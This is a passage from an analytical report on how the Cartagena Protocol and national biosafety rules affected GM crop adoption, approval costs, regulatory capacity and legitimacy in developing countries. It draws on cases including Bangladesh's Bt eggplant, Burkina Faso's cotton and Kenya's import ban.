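A fair test would compare countries that joined the Protocol with similar countries that did not. Africa has only three non-members: Equatorial Guinea, São Tomé and Príncipe, and South Sudan. None of them grows GM crops, but their position on a biosafety treaty does not plausibly explain that. Brazil, India, China, Pakistan and Paraguay are all Parties, and each grows GM crops on more than a million hectares. Argentina, a large grower that did not join, began planting in 1996, before the treaty existed.

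Many Parties to the Protocol were never likely to plant genetically modified crops. Companies have no reason to offer herbicide-tolerant soybeans to Kiribati or the Maldives, for example. Counting such countries as held back by the rules would exaggerate the rules' effect.

A national biosafety law also doesn't reliably show whether a government will allow GM crops. Njagi and colleagues report that Zambia, Mali, Senegal, Niger, Benin, Namibia and Côte d'Ivoire have laws but grow no GM crops. In Uganda, which has no such law, scientists keep testing GM crops, but farmers cannot plant them because President Museveni rejected the bill that would have allowed their approval for sale. Rwanda's biosafety law, passed in February 2024, opened the way to planting. The country launched a GM crop program that October and had received applications for two crops by June 2026.

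Ethiopia comes closer to a before-and-after test. Its negotiator had led the campaign for a strict Protocol, and in 2009 the country passed a demanding law of its own. No GM crop reached farmers while that law was in force. The government loosened it in 2015, then approved Bt cotton in 2019 and three insect-resistant, drought-tolerant maize hybrids in 2025. The 2009 law probably kept the crops out. But the government loosened it largely because it wanted cotton for a growing textile industry, so ministers had changed their minds before they changed the rules.

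Tanzania is a useful comparison with Ethiopia. It replaced strict liability with a rule that requires proof of fault. This let developers run field trials of maize and cassava, but the government has still not approved a genetically modified crop for farmers to grow.

### How long approval takes and what it costs

Legal deadlines explain little of the wait. Ongu and colleagues found that regulators must decide on a field trial application within 90 days in Uganda, 150 in Kenya and 270 in Nigeria. Sweden allows 120 days. Nigeria has approved three crops despite having the longest deadline, while Uganda, with the shortest, has no legal route to commercial planting.

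Other steps take up those years. A developer needs several seasons of trials, a food safety file, an environmental assessment, a decision by a minister or a committee, registration of the variety, and then enough seed to sell. Lawsuits can stop the process at any point. Kenya authorized the release of insect-resistant maize in 2022, the year it lifted a ten-year ban on GM food imports, but Njagi and colleagues report that court cases have stalled the crop since.

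Published estimates of the cost of a genetically modified crop run from about one million dollars to well over a hundred million, mainly because they count different things. *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants* brings several together. Two non-profit institutions developing a single blight-resistant potato for poor farmers in one developing country could expect to spend $1.3 million to $1.5 million over eight or nine years. For insect-resistant or herbicide-tolerant maize, complying with regulations alone cost between $6 million and $16 million. Six companies put the full cost of a new trait, from discovery to authorization, at $136 million, including $35 million for regulation.

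The potato figure is the most relevant one for a public breeder in East Africa, and a donor could easily cover it. Campaigners for lighter regulation usually quote the company figure, but it covers a product for the world market. American farmers will not risk planting a company's maize seed unless Europe, Japan and other buying countries have approved the crop for import, so much of the $35 million goes to meeting rules in rich countries.

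Bringing a GM crop to market has also become slower. *Introduction and scientific justification of data transportability for confined field testing* cites a 2022 industry survey of the four leading developers, BASF, Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta. In that survey, the average time rose from 13.1 years for launches in 2008–2012 to 16.5 years for launches in 2017–2022, and regulation made up 37.6 percent of the total cost. The companies benefit if governments believe these figures, but they are also the only ones with the accounts.

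Gene editing allows a cleaner estimate because governments can regulate the same plant in two ways. *Rethinking gene-edited crop regulation* estimates that bringing an edited crop to market could cost about $24.5 million and take up to 14 years if governments regulate it as a GM organism, but about $10.5 million and less than five years if they treat it like a conventionally bred plant. On these numbers, GM rules account for more than half the cost and most of the wait. The figures are projections, though, and the paper argues for exempting most edited crops.

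### Why a fixed cost falls hardest on small markets

A safety file costs about the same whether farmers plant a thousand hectares or a million. Suppose approval in one country costs $10 million, which is within the range for maize. To recover that over ten years with a 5 percent return, the developer has to collect about $1.3 million a year.

South Africa shows how much the cost of approval per hectare depends on the area planted. According to ISAAA AfriCenter's *Africa Top Ten Facts on Biotech and Biosafety* (2024), its farmers planted about 1.95 million hectares of GM maize and about 44,000 hectares of GM cotton in 2023. The cost of approval comes to 66 cents per hectare a year when spread over the maize and about $29 when spread over the cotton. A maize grower would hardly notice the charge, but a cotton grower might well decide that ordinary seed was the better buy.

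All the cotton grown in South Africa now carries a GM trait. This was possible because the developer had already prepared a regulatory file for the United States and other large markets and could reuse most of it. A crop grown only in Africa has no large market where sales could cover the cost of the first file. The problem is worse for cassava, because farmers replant it from cuttings and seldom buy it twice, so the developer has almost no sales from which to recover that cost.

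The American record fits this account. Of 136 petitions the US Department of Agriculture granted under its older rules, 109 were for seven major crops such as maize, soybean and cotton, and 80 involved only herbicide or insect resistance, according to *USDA’s revised biotechnology regulation’s contribution to increasing agricultural sustainability*. The United States is outside the Protocol, so expensive approval evidently narrows the choice of crops with or without the treaty. A poor country is affected even if its own rules are light, because companies decide what to develop with the big markets in mind.

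Governments could share the cost of field trials by accepting data from countries with a similar climate and wild plants. The Protocol permits this but also lets each importing government require local trials.

### What a delay costs

Late approval costs a country money even if the crop eventually arrives. Suppose a crop would bring the country's farmers $10 million a year indefinitely. Discounted at 5 percent a year, those benefits are worth 10 ÷ 0.05, or $200 million, today. If approval comes ten years late, they are worth 200 ÷ 1.05¹⁰, or about $123 million. The country loses about $77 million, the present value of the first ten years of benefits.

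The share lost depends on the assumptions. If a better seed would replace the crop after twenty years with or without the delay, the original stream of benefits is worth only about $125 million, and a ten-year delay eliminates 62 percent of it instead of 39 percent. If farmers would have adopted the crop slowly, the early years are worth less, so the loss is smaller.

Delay can also be worthwhile. If ten years of study had a one-in-ten chance of preventing lasting damage, waiting would be justified only if that damage came to more than about $770 million. A regulator might find that plausible for a crop with a close wild relative in a centre of origin, but it would be much harder to believe for a cotton variety that other countries had already grown for twenty years.

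Wesseler, Smart and colleagues (2017), in *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*, did a more careful version of this calculation using a real option model, a method from finance that puts a value on being able to wait. Approving a crop may do irreversible harm, and waiting brings information about that risk, so a government can be right to delay a crop even when its expected benefits are positive. The model finds how large the possible harm would have to be to justify the delay. It assumes that farmers adopt the crop gradually and that better harvests reduce malnutrition.

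The study applied the method to a disease-resistant cooking banana in Uganda, insect-resistant maize in Kenya and pod-borer-resistant cowpea in Nigeria. It estimated that each year of delay to the cowpea cost Nigeria between $33 million and $46 million and led to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. Introducing the maize in Kenya in 2006 could have saved an estimated 440 to 4,000 lives over the following decade, and introducing the banana in Uganda in 2007 could have saved an estimated 500 to 5,500.

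The money estimates are plausible for a crop that millions of Nigerians eat. The estimates of lives lost are much weaker, as the thirtyfold range for cowpea suggests, because they depend on linking pest damage to harvests, harvests to diets, and diets to child deaths. The starting dates are also doubtful. Ugandan scientists began field tests of a banana of this kind only in about 2007, so farmers could hardly have been growing it that year under any rules. Some of what the study counts as regulatory delay was time breeders needed to produce a working plant.

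Nigeria's regulator eventually approved the GM cowpea in 2019. Ghana's farmers began planting a GM cowpea in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global.

Calculations like these also depend on crops performing well on ordinary farms. The evidence for insect-resistant cotton is good. Indian smallholders who adopted it harvested about 24 percent more and made 50 percent more profit, according to a study cited in the African Biosafety Network of Expertise's *Adoption Processes and Regulatory Challenges for Genetically Modified Crops in Developing Countries* (2013), a NEPAD brief for African regulators. *Removing politics from innovations that improve food security* reports a three-year study in South Africa in which women who grew GM maize spent 10 to 12 fewer days per season weeding by hand. Weeding is among the hardest jobs on a small farm, so this is a gain even where yields do not change.

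### One eggplant, three countries

Eggplant comes closest to a natural experiment. The fruit and shoot borer, a caterpillar that tunnels into the plant, damages the crop across South and Southeast Asia. Infestation can exceed 90 percent, and researchers have estimated possible yield losses of up to 86 percent in Bangladesh, according to *Genetically Engineered Crops*. Farmers respond by spraying insecticide, often many times a season.

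The Indian seed company Mahyco inserted a Bt gene that kills the borer into eggplant. *Bt Eggplant Project in Bangladesh* (Shelton, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) describes how a partnership that included Mahyco, USAID and the Indian consultancy Sathguru helped bring the trait to Bangladesh. Public breeders in India and the Philippines also put it into local varieties. All three countries had the same pest, considered the same gene and were Parties to the Protocol.

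India's regulator cleared genetically modified eggplant in October 2009. Jairam Ramesh, the environment minister, then held public hearings in seven cities and in February 2010 imposed a moratorium that was still in force more than a decade later. He cited the lack of scientific consensus, the objections of state governments and India's status as a center of eggplant diversity. Bangladesh approved four varieties in October 2013 and gave seedlings to 20 farmers the following January. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2022, but a court revoked the permits in 2024.

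Bangladesh's results show what the other two countries gave up. By 2018, 20,695 farmers were growing the crop on 2,975 hectares, according to *Transgenic and genome-edited fruits*. Public agencies supplied the seed at little or no cost. Yields were 20 percent higher than for ordinary eggplant that year, the fruit sold for 10 percent more, and farm income rose by $616 to $704 per hectare. In 2016, growers spent 61 percent less on pesticides.

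Other studies mostly agree on the direction of the effect but not its size. *Impact of genetically modified Brinjal (Bt brinjal) on farmers' income and production* reports a 51 percent gain in yield from a randomized trial, in which researchers rather than farmers decided who received the seed. That design is more trustworthy because keen and skilled farmers tend to try new seed first and would do better anyway. The gap between 20 and 51 percent probably reflects differences in how bad the borer was and how heavily the comparison farmers sprayed. Of the 101 growers Haque and Saha (2020) interviewed for *Biosafety Measures, Socio-Economic Impacts and Challenges of Bt-brinjal Cultivation in Bangladesh*, 75 percent reported higher yields and 72 percent higher income, but only 52 percent planted border crops, one of the standard precautions.

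The benefits reached a modest number of people. Bangladesh grows eggplant on roughly 50,000 hectares, and after four years the genetically modified crop covered about 6 percent of that area, even though the seed was free and the trait worked. Adoption might have been slow in India too, which would limit the estimated loss there. If Indian farmers had switched a tenth of their roughly 700,000 hectares of eggplant and gained as much per hectare as Bangladeshi farmers did, they would have gained about $45 million a year. The true figure could be lower, because Indian growers might have paid for their seed, or higher if adoption had kept rising.

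The comparison shows that membership in the treaty does not determine what happens to a crop. Scientific reviewers in all three countries judged the eggplant safe to grow. A minister stopped it in India, judges stopped it in the Philippines, and the agriculture minister strongly supported it in Bangladesh. All of them could say they were applying precaution.

The comparison between India and Bangladesh is imperfect. India had far larger campaign networks, a free press that covered the hearings closely, and recent arguments over the price of Bt cotton seed. In Bangladesh, a public institute owned the varieties, which weakened the complaint that a company would control the food supply. But Bangladesh did not approve every crop easily. Its scientists applied in 2017 to release Golden Rice, which contains a source of vitamin A, and waited years without a decision.

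### What else kept the crops out

An approved crop still needs a company to supply the seed, a price that farmers can afford and a buyer for the harvest. ISAAA, which promotes GM crops, says approved crops fail to reach fields because of seed supply and cost, farmers' preferences, lawsuits and public attitudes, as well as regulation. Most African smallholders save at least part of their seed, and in many districts the nearest shop with certified seed is far away.

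Access to credit can matter as much as the seed itself. On South Africa's Makhathini Flats, smallholders took up Bt cotton within a few years of its approval in the late 1990s. Most stopped growing cotton after 2002, when the company that had lent them money against the harvest stopped lending, even though the trait still worked and the crop was still approved.

Patents slow the spread of genetically modified crops less than campaigners usually claim, at least in the smallest markets. Companies often do not patent a seed where they expect few sales, so local breeders can legally use the gene. But the breeders still need the company's plant lines and safety data, which the company can withhold or charge for. Donated traits solve part of this problem. Developers gave the Bt eggplant trait to public institutes and have made the genes in TELA maize, an insect-resistant and drought-tolerant maize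 for Africa, available without royalties. In larger markets the price of the trait can be a barrier. India's state governments forced down the price of Bt cotton seed in 2006, from around 1,600 rupees a packet to about 750.

The main rival explanation is that companies sold few GM crops that suited these countries. Soybean, maize, cotton and canola make up 99.2 percent of the world's GM area, according to Inf'OGM, a French organization critical of the technology. Many Africans rely on cassava, sorghum, millet, yams or teff, and no company was selling GM versions of these in 2000 or 2010. A country without a suitable GM crop would have planted none, whatever its rules.

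This explanation is hard to separate from the cost of approval, since high fixed costs are one reason that nobody developed those crops. But even without regulation, a company would have expected little profit from cassava farmers who replant their own cuttings. I doubt lighter rules alone would have produced a private market in GM cassava, although they would have helped public breeders.

Burkina Faso is the clearest case of a country dropping a GM crop for reasons unrelated to safety. It approved Bt cotton in 2008 after working with Monsanto to put the gene into local varieties. Farmers liked it, and surveys found yields about a fifth higher. By 2014 some 140,000 farmers were growing it. But the cotton companies, which buy the whole national crop and sell the lint abroad, complained that the GM cotton had shorter fibres and gave less lint per tonne. Burkina Faso had earned a higher price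 for its long fibres, so the companies lost money on every bale. They demanded some $80 million in compensation from Monsanto and took farmers back to conventional seed from 2015.

The fault seems to have come from how breeders moved the gene into the local plants, not from the Bt protein. No regulator ordered the withdrawal, and the Protocol had no bearing on it. But the case shows a gap in an approval process built around hazards. Biosafety reviewers assess whether a crop might harm people or wildlife, not the length of its fibre, so officials approved cotton that was safe to grow but unprofitable to sell.

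### Seeds that farmers planted without permission

Where farmers wanted a GM crop badly enough, the rules often failed to stop them. The African Biosafety Network of Expertise looked at the 11 countries that grew more than a million hectares of GM crops in 2012 and found that only five had introduced them in an orderly way. In the other six, all developing countries, people smuggled seeds in, planted them before approval, or sold unapproved seeds alongside approved ones.

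| Country | Crop | Planting without approval | First official approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Insect-resistant cotton | After 1997, illegal varieties at one point outnumbered legal ones | 1997 |
| India | Insect-resistant cotton | About 11,000 hectares found in 2001 | 2002 |
| Brazil | Herbicide-tolerant soybean | Seed smuggled from Argentina in the 1990s | 2003, after lawsuits blocked a 1998 clearance |
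| Paraguay | Herbicide-tolerant soybean | From 1997 | 2004 |
| Bolivia | Herbicide-tolerant soybean | From the late 1990s | 2005 |
| Pakistan | Insect-resistant cotton | From 2002 | 2010 |

In India, a local company sold Bt cotton seed while Mahyco's application was still with the regulator. Officials discovered the sales in 2001. The crop had plainly resisted the bollworm, which made it politically difficult to refuse Mahyco's application. The government approved Mahyco's varieties the next year. The illegal trade continued, and by 2004 unapproved seed may have covered more than half of India's Bt cotton area.

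Brazil's biosafety commission cleared a GM soybean in 1998, but lawsuits kept it off the market. By then, farmers in the south were planting seed from Argentina, where the crop was legal and the climate was similar. Soybeans mostly pollinate themselves, so farmers can replant part of their harvest without losing the trait. The government gave in with a one-year permit in 2003 and passed a full law in 2005. Paraguay legalized GM soybeans in 2004, when they already made up about 80 percent of the crop.

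Paraguay approved genetically modified soybeans seven years after farmers first planted them illegally, but most of its soybean growers did not wait that long for the benefits. A study that dated adoption from legal approval would greatly overstate their losses from the delay.

Illegal seed had drawbacks. Pakistan's first smuggled cotton varieties did poorly because breeders had not adapted them to local conditions. In China, the approved varieties yielded more and needed less pesticide than the unapproved ones. Farmers who bought seed on the black market also had nobody to complain to when it failed, and they got no advice on how to slow the evolution of resistance in the pest. A working regulator would have helped them, and the African Biosafety Network of Expertise sees this as a reason to make approval faster and more predictable.

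The brief concludes that strict or indecisive rules do not keep GM crops out. Its sample cannot support so broad a claim, because it includes only countries that ended up growing GM crops on a huge scale and so leaves out any country whose rules kept the seeds out. Most of the illegal planting also began before the Protocol took effect in 2003, so it provides evidence about national regulators but little about the treaty.

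The brief expected GM seed to leak across African borders as it had in Latin America, but no leakage on that scale has come to light. Brazilian soybean growers had large farms, cash, and a neighbouring country with the right seed. Ugandan families who want virus-resistant cassava can't buy it from a neighbouring country, because public laboratories are almost the only ones developing it. A missing law or an undecided minister can therefore stop such a crop from being planted at all.

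## Did the regime build local capacity to judge risks?

Governments that joined the Cartagena Protocol took on a duty to judge risks, and many had no staff who could do it. Between 2001 and 2015 the Global Environment Facility (GEF), the treaty's funder, set aside about $106 million to help them. Most developing countries ended up with a biosafety law or at least a draft. Far fewer can review an application themselves, and few can check what happens once farmers start planting.

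### Four levels of capacity

A country needs a law, people who can review an application, an authority that can reach a decision, and a way to monitor fields and shipments afterward. It can have any one of these without the others. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of Information on the Status of Implementation of the Protocol* (2012) draws on 143 member governments' descriptions of their own systems as of 2011.

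| Region | Governments reporting | Legal and administrative measures fully in place | Able to assess risks | Procedure for deciding on a release | Measures to control risks after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 49 | 9 | 11 | 25 | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 35 | 11 | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 21 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 19 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
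| Western Europe and others | 19 | 18 | 19 | 19 | 17 |

In Africa, 25 governments had a procedure for deciding on an application, but only 11 said they could assess its risks. So at least 14 could have approved or refused a crop without being able to judge its risks. Nobody verified these answers, and governments may have used "fully" and "partially" to mean different things. Most systems were untested, since 103 of the 143 governments had never received an application to release a modified organism.

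The next round of reports showed some improvement. *Terminal Evaluation of the Project "Development of National Biosafety Frameworks"* (Risoli and Niggebrügge, 2016) drew on 112 of them. The share of governments with a fully working legal framework was 30 percent in Africa, 42 percent in Asia and 25 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean. The 2011 figures work out to 18, 31 and 10 percent. Some of the rise may only reflect which governments had replied by then. In 2018, fifteen years after the treaty took effect, the Parties noted that only about half of them had fully introduced the measures it requires.

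Some countries were stuck at the first level. Laos took about ten years to pass a law, and Guatemala's draft system could not operate because nobody had approved the regulations.

Honduras and Kenya had the law in place and had approved crops, but they depended on other people's science. Officials in both countries told Risoli and Niggebrügge that they could not improve on the existing assessments, which came from the company or from richer governments. The evaluators agreed. They quote Julian Kinderlerer, a biosafety specialist, who says a government can either assess the risk itself or audit the applicant's assessment. Auditing takes fewer people, but they have to know enough to notice what a company left out.

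Few countries regularly make biosafety decisions. By February 2016, 28 of the countries eligible for GEF money had posted decisions on the Biosafety Clearing-House. Ten of them accounted for 93 percent of those decisions: Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, South Africa, Turkey, Uruguay and Vietnam. The count misses some active regulators, because governments often fail to post. Paraguay had handled more than ten applications in three years and posted none of its decisions. These gaps in posting were a poor return on a separate $14.9 million project, approved in 2004, in which UNEP, the UN's environment agency, trained officials in 112 countries to use the Clearing-House.

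Monitoring is the weakest level. Of the 37 countries that Risoli and Niggebrügge studied closely, 14 could detect GM material in a certified laboratory and nine could fully enforce the rules on shipping documents. Even South Africa, which has Africa's longest record of approvals, struggled with monitoring. Farmers who grew insect-resistant maize there had to plant some ordinary maize beside it, so that susceptible insects would survive and slow the spread of resistance. Many ignored the rule in the early years, and by 2007 scientists had found stem borers that the crop no longer killed.

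### What the drafting program paid for

UNEP helped 18 governments prepare national biosafety frameworks in a pilot project approved in 1997, and in 2001 it began a program for other countries. A framework combines a policy, a legal regime, a procedure for handling applications, a monitoring plan and rules on public participation. UNEP planned to help 100 countries in three and a half years and helped 123 over about a decade. The program cost roughly $47 million, of which the GEF paid $33.8 million and UNEP and the countries paid the rest.

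Every country followed the same plan, which was meant to take 18 months. Officials surveyed existing laws and expertise, consulted on the gaps, and drafted the framework. In the 37-country sample, the work took more than three years on average and as many as eight in some countries.

Only half of the GEF's money was spent inside the countries, an average of $137,000 each. The other half paid for workshops, manuals and UNEP's team. Management alone cost about $11 million, compared with roughly $4 million in the original budget. Nearly 1,300 people attended 17 regional workshops, which usually lasted about four days, enough time to explain what a risk assessment is but not to teach anyone to do one.

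The program originally aimed for countries to have laws, regulations or guidelines in force, but UNEP later reduced this goal to completing a draft. The program did fairly well by that lower standard. Risoli and Niggebrügge rated 23 of the 37 sampled frameworks moderately satisfactory or better and seven unsatisfactory. They found no link between how much money a country received and the quality of its work, since some good frameworks cost $100,000 and some poor ones cost $180,000.

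Many countries did not turn their drafts into working systems. The evaluators estimated that by 2016, 25 to 30 percent of the countries had a largely working system, 40 to 50 percent had made some progress but still lacked essential parts, such as regulations, and the remaining 25 to 30 percent had done almost nothing since finishing the draft.

The GEF Evaluation Office (2006) anticipated this problem. It reported to the GEF's governing council, separately from the staff who ran the grants, and its evaluators visited 11 countries. They found that the program worked best in countries that already had biosafety experience, that UNEP had too little money and too rigid a design to handle the differences between countries, and that the training in risk assessment was mostly introductory. Ten years later, Risoli and Niggebrügge thought this slightly harsh, because many inexperienced countries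 had since finished respectable drafts. But those drafts don't show that the training was adequate, because a consultant can help write a law in a year and a risk assessor takes much longer to train.

### When the projects ended

Donors paid for a second stage, in which countries were to turn drafts into working systems. UNEP (2012) evaluated 15 of these projects, which ran between 2002 and 2011, and the GEF approved dozens more. The projects could be very slow, and Ecuador's ran from 2010 to 2022 (UNEP, 2024).

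The GEF's biosafety funding fell from about $75 million in the four-year round that began in 2006 to about $40 million in the next and $30 million in the one after that. This was partly because the GEF began giving each country a single allocation for biodiversity, so biosafety laboratories had to compete with national parks and threatened species. Treaty officials regarded this as a flaw in the funding system, but it was also a sign of governments' priorities, since many chose to spend their allocations on other things.

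Few governments made up the difference. In 2011, 26 of the 49 African members that submitted reports had no regular way to budget for biosafety. Eight countries in the 37-country sample said their framework was fully or partly in place but gave it no money. Staff also left, and UNEP's own team shrank from more than ten people in 2003 to two officers by 2016.

In *The Status and Impact of Biosafety Regulation in Developing Economies*, a World Bank study, McLean, Foley and Pehu (2012) similarly blamed weak political and financial commitment and a shortage of skilled people and capable institutions. They also blamed donors' training projects, which competed with or duplicated one another, and the lack of products to regulate in many countries.

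The study came from inside the field, as McLean directed a risk assessment center at the research foundation of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), an organization that food and seed companies helped to fund. Four months after the study appeared, the World Bank announced a $1.2 million grant to a partnership that included this center, according to ISAAA's *World Bank Grant to Foster Technical Cooperation on Biosafety* (2012). Paraguay, Tanzania, Kenya, Bangladesh and Vietnam were to receive the first training. These ties are a reason to treat the study's recommendations, which favour simpler approval, with care. Its finding about missing products is more reliable because the treaty's own figures support it.

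### Nigeria and Mauritius

Nigeria built its regulator while its scientists were developing a crop for it to assess. The Institute for Agricultural Research, a public body in Zaria, was breeding a cowpea that resists the pod borer. Monsanto had donated the gene, Australian scientists had inserted it, and the African Agricultural Technology Foundation in Nairobi coordinated the work. Field trials were under way years before Nigeria had a biosafety law.

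The 2015 law created the National Biosafety Management Agency. The agency's early years overlapped with a UNEP and GEF project that ran from 2012 to 2017, according to UNEP's *Terminal Evaluation of the UN Environment-GEF Project* (2018). The agency approved Monsanto's insect-resistant cotton in 2016 and the cowpea in January 2019. Cowpea seed reached farmers in 2021.

The cowpea was harder for Nigeria's reviewers to assess than the cotton. Other governments had been assessing similar cotton for twenty years, so the reviewers had plenty of work to consult, but no country had approved a GM cowpea before. Many of the crop's wild relatives grow in West Africa, so the reviewers also had to consider whether the gene would spread into them and whether it would matter if it did. They still relied heavily on the developers' data, as regulators almost everywhere do.

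A regulator can be skilled at judging risks without being independent. Nigerian campaigners complained that the government's biotechnology agency had applied jointly with Monsanto for maize trials while holding a seat on the regulator's board. The objection was fair, and more training would not have addressed it.

Mauritius had help earlier, as one of the 18 countries in UNEP's pilot project and later in the second stage. Its parliament passed a law on GM organisms in 2004, but the government put only part of it into force. UNEP's evaluators, reviewing the second project in 2014, found that the missing regulations were holding up the whole system and that trained people were losing their skills. Mongolia had a similar problem. Its officials had attended the courses and broadcast a weekly radio program on biosafety, but they had never handled a real application, and its evaluators wrote that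 risk assessment remained a theoretical notion.

Nigeria and Mauritius differ too much for the contrast between them to show that better training produces better regulators. Nigeria has more than 200 million people, a large research system and a crop that millions of them eat. Mauritius has about 1.3 million people and little farmland beyond its sugar estates, so few companies had reason to apply. Reviewers seem to learn mostly by reviewing applications, and an office that receives one in ten years will struggle to keep staff who can assess it.

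### The dispute over donor training

UNEP competed with other programs to build biosafety capacity. USAID funded the Program for Biosafety Systems, which the International Food Policy Research Institute in Washington ran. The Gates Foundation gave about $10 million to set up the African Biosafety Network of Expertise, a body within NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, that advises regulators. Germany paid for biosafety staff at the African Union Commission, who worked on the Union's strict model law. So the Commission promoted a strict law with German money, while NEPAD trained regulators with money from a foundation that also funds GM crop research.

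Swanby's organization, now called the African Centre for Biodiversity, has campaigned for years against the American training, which it sees as a way to promote light regulation. Her case also covers USAID's other program, at Michigan State University, which ran about a dozen crop development projects with public research institutes in at least seven African countries. In her account, these projects trained scientists who would later advise their governments, and the field trials gave officials a real case to write the rules around. None of the crops had reached the market when she wrote. Michigan State was also a partner in the Gates-funded network.

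The trainers replied that governments make the decisions and that trainers only supply scientific and legal help. They presented the network as a way to help regulators decide whether a product is safe, and a regulator who can read a safety file is also better equipped to reject one. Uganda's record partly supports them. The American program worked there for years, and the country still has no law under which a GM crop could go on sale, so if the training was meant to win approvals, it had little success there.

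Training in regulation can hardly be neutral, because somebody has to decide whether a course covers social and economic effects, whether it treats strict liability as sensible or as a deterrent to research, and how much evidence should be enough. An African Union panel recommended in 2007 that regulation promote innovation as well as protect health and the environment. That is a reasonable policy choice, but a trainer who starts from it will teach a different course from one who starts from the model law.

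According to the GEF Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of GEF Support for Biosafety*, some critics thought the funding for UNEP's drafting program favoured the biotechnology industry, and others thought it favoured the industry's opponents. The office judged it neutral and consistent with the Protocol. Complaints from both sides do not prove neutrality, but the program left governments more of the policy choice than a program attached to particular crops could.

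The American part of this contest has largely ended. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid. It cancelled most USAID programs within weeks and closed the agency in July. Michigan State's partnership on a blight-resistant potato in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria lost its funding. Nobody seems to have published a count of the training places or regulatory posts that disappeared. The most likely damage to regulators is indirect, because USAID helped pay for the public-sector crops they reviewed, and they may now have fewer to review. Critics who saw American aid as pressure have less pressure to fear, but no other donor has offered to replace the money.

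### Why countries rarely pool their reviews

If most countries see few applications, sharing reviewers is the obvious remedy. If a competent review team costs $300,000 a year and a country receives one application every five years, each decision costs $1.5 million. If 12 such countries share the team, it handles about 2.4 applications a year at $125,000 each. Each government then pays $25,000 a year, and the reviewers get regular practice.

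McLean and colleagues recommended that African regional blocs harmonize their guidelines for risk assessment. According to ISAAA's *World Bank Report Urges African Countries to Harmonize Biosafety Regulation* (2012), they argued in part that this would attract investment, since a developer who could satisfy several countries with one file would have a larger market.

Regional projects have made little progress. UNEP's biosafety unit drafted nine regional or subregional projects, but only one, in the Caribbean, went ahead. An Indian Ocean project collapsed because only Madagascar offered any money. The GEF's funding rules made joint projects harder, because each government had to give up part of its own allocation to pay for a shared office that it would not control. The evaluators thought that the Caribbean project and a separate World Bank project for five West African countries both showed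 how hard regional projects are to manage. Regional bodies that know biosafety and can run a project are also hard to find.

The deeper problem is that neighbouring countries disagree about GM crops. A government that wants to keep them out has little reason to trust a panel that also serves a government eager to plant them. Campaigners such as Swanby have encouraged this distrust by presenting regional rules as a way to bypass national decisions.

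In 2014 the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa, a trade bloc, adopted a compromise under which a regional panel would assess a crop once and each member would still decide whether to allow planting. But governments have kept using their national offices. Malawi, Eswatini, Ethiopia and Kenya have each approved insect-resistant cotton since then, after their own reviews.

The GEF Evaluation Office found real harmonization only among the countries then preparing to join the European Union. Entry required them to adopt European law, so they did not have to agree on a common position among themselves. No African or Asian bloc can offer a reward comparable to EU membership.

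Countries can share some parts of a GM crop's risk review more easily than others. The inserted gene and the protein it makes are the same in Malawi as in Kenya, so one team could check the toxicity data for both. Wild relatives, pests and farming practices differ, so each country has good reason to study those itself. Cooperation on detecting GM material would also help, and countries can share test methods without agreeing on whether to plant the crops. Bhutan's laboratory had trouble buying the chemicals it needs for detection because its orders were too small for suppliers to bid on, and its evaluators suggested that small neighbouring countries buy together. Southern African countries already had a network of detection laboratories by 2016.

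## Were the rules accepted as legitimate?

Few governments have disputed the Cartagena Protocol itself, and its membership has kept growing. The serious conflicts have been domestic, over decisions that presidents, regulators and judges made about particular crops.

People may accept a rule because they had a say in making it, because officials apply it fairly, or because they like its results. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input from output legitimacy, and Vivien Schmidt added throughput in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013).

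A rule can have one kind of legitimacy without the others. African governments helped demand and write the Protocol, but that did not guarantee a Ugandan farmer a fair hearing or a better crop. Burkina Faso's GM cotton passed an orderly safety review but later lost money for the companies that bought it. Brazil's smuggled soybeans had no approval, yet the farmers who planted them were happy with the results.

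### Kenya's ban on GM food

In 2009 Kenya's parliament passed a Biosafety Act that created the National Biosafety Authority to review GM products. On 8 November 2012 the cabinet bypassed the authority and banned imports of GM food on health grounds.

Ministers relied heavily on a French study published that September. The biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and his colleagues reported more tumours and earlier deaths in rats that ate a herbicide-tolerant maize or drank water containing the weedkiller. The study used only ten rats of each sex per group, from a strain that often develops tumours anyway, so chance could easily explain the differences. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013, but Kenya kept its ban. Another journal republished the paper the next year.

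Kenyans eat maize almost every day, and the state had little ability to test what came through its ports. This gave the ban's defenders a better argument than the rat study, but the 2009 Act already let the authority refuse a product for reasons like these, as long as it reviewed the product and explained its decision.

Kenya's government came close to lifting its ban on GM food several times. *Uganda progresses in ag biotech research but lags behind in implementation* (2015), published by the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that favours GM crops, reported that Kenya was about to do so, but the ban lasted nearly seven more years. In the meantime the government approved GM cotton for planting, which did not conflict with the food ban.

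William Ruto became president in September 2022, and his cabinet lifted the ban on 3 October, during the region's worst drought in about forty years. The government argued that scientific bodies had found approved GM foods safe and that the country needed both food and hardier crops. Each product still needed the authority's consent after the ban was lifted.

The government had given the public no real chance to comment. In November the trade minister, Moses Kuria, announced imports of up to ten million bags of maize, including GM maize, and joked that Kenyans already faced so many ways to die that GM food could join the list. The Kenyan Peasants League, a group of small-scale farmers, went to court, arguing that the government had skipped the public participation that Kenya's 2010 constitution requires and that GM crops threatened food safety and farmers' control of their seed.

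The courts then reached conflicting decisions:

- **November 2022:** The High Court froze GM imports while it considered the case.
- **October 2023:** The Environment and Land Court dismissed a separate challenge by the Law Society of Kenya. The judge found no evidence that the regulators had broken the law, and said the country had to trust its institutions and call them to order when they failed.
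- **November 2024:** The High Court dismissed the remaining petitions, largely because another court had already ruled on the same issues.
- **March 2025:** The Court of Appeal restored the freeze while it considered an appeal.

The lawsuits were still holding up insect-resistant maize in 2026, and no final ruling seems to have ended them. The authority has kept working in the meantime. In July 2026 it told customs and plant health officers that every GM import, including animals, microorganisms and veterinary vaccines, needs its clearance, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

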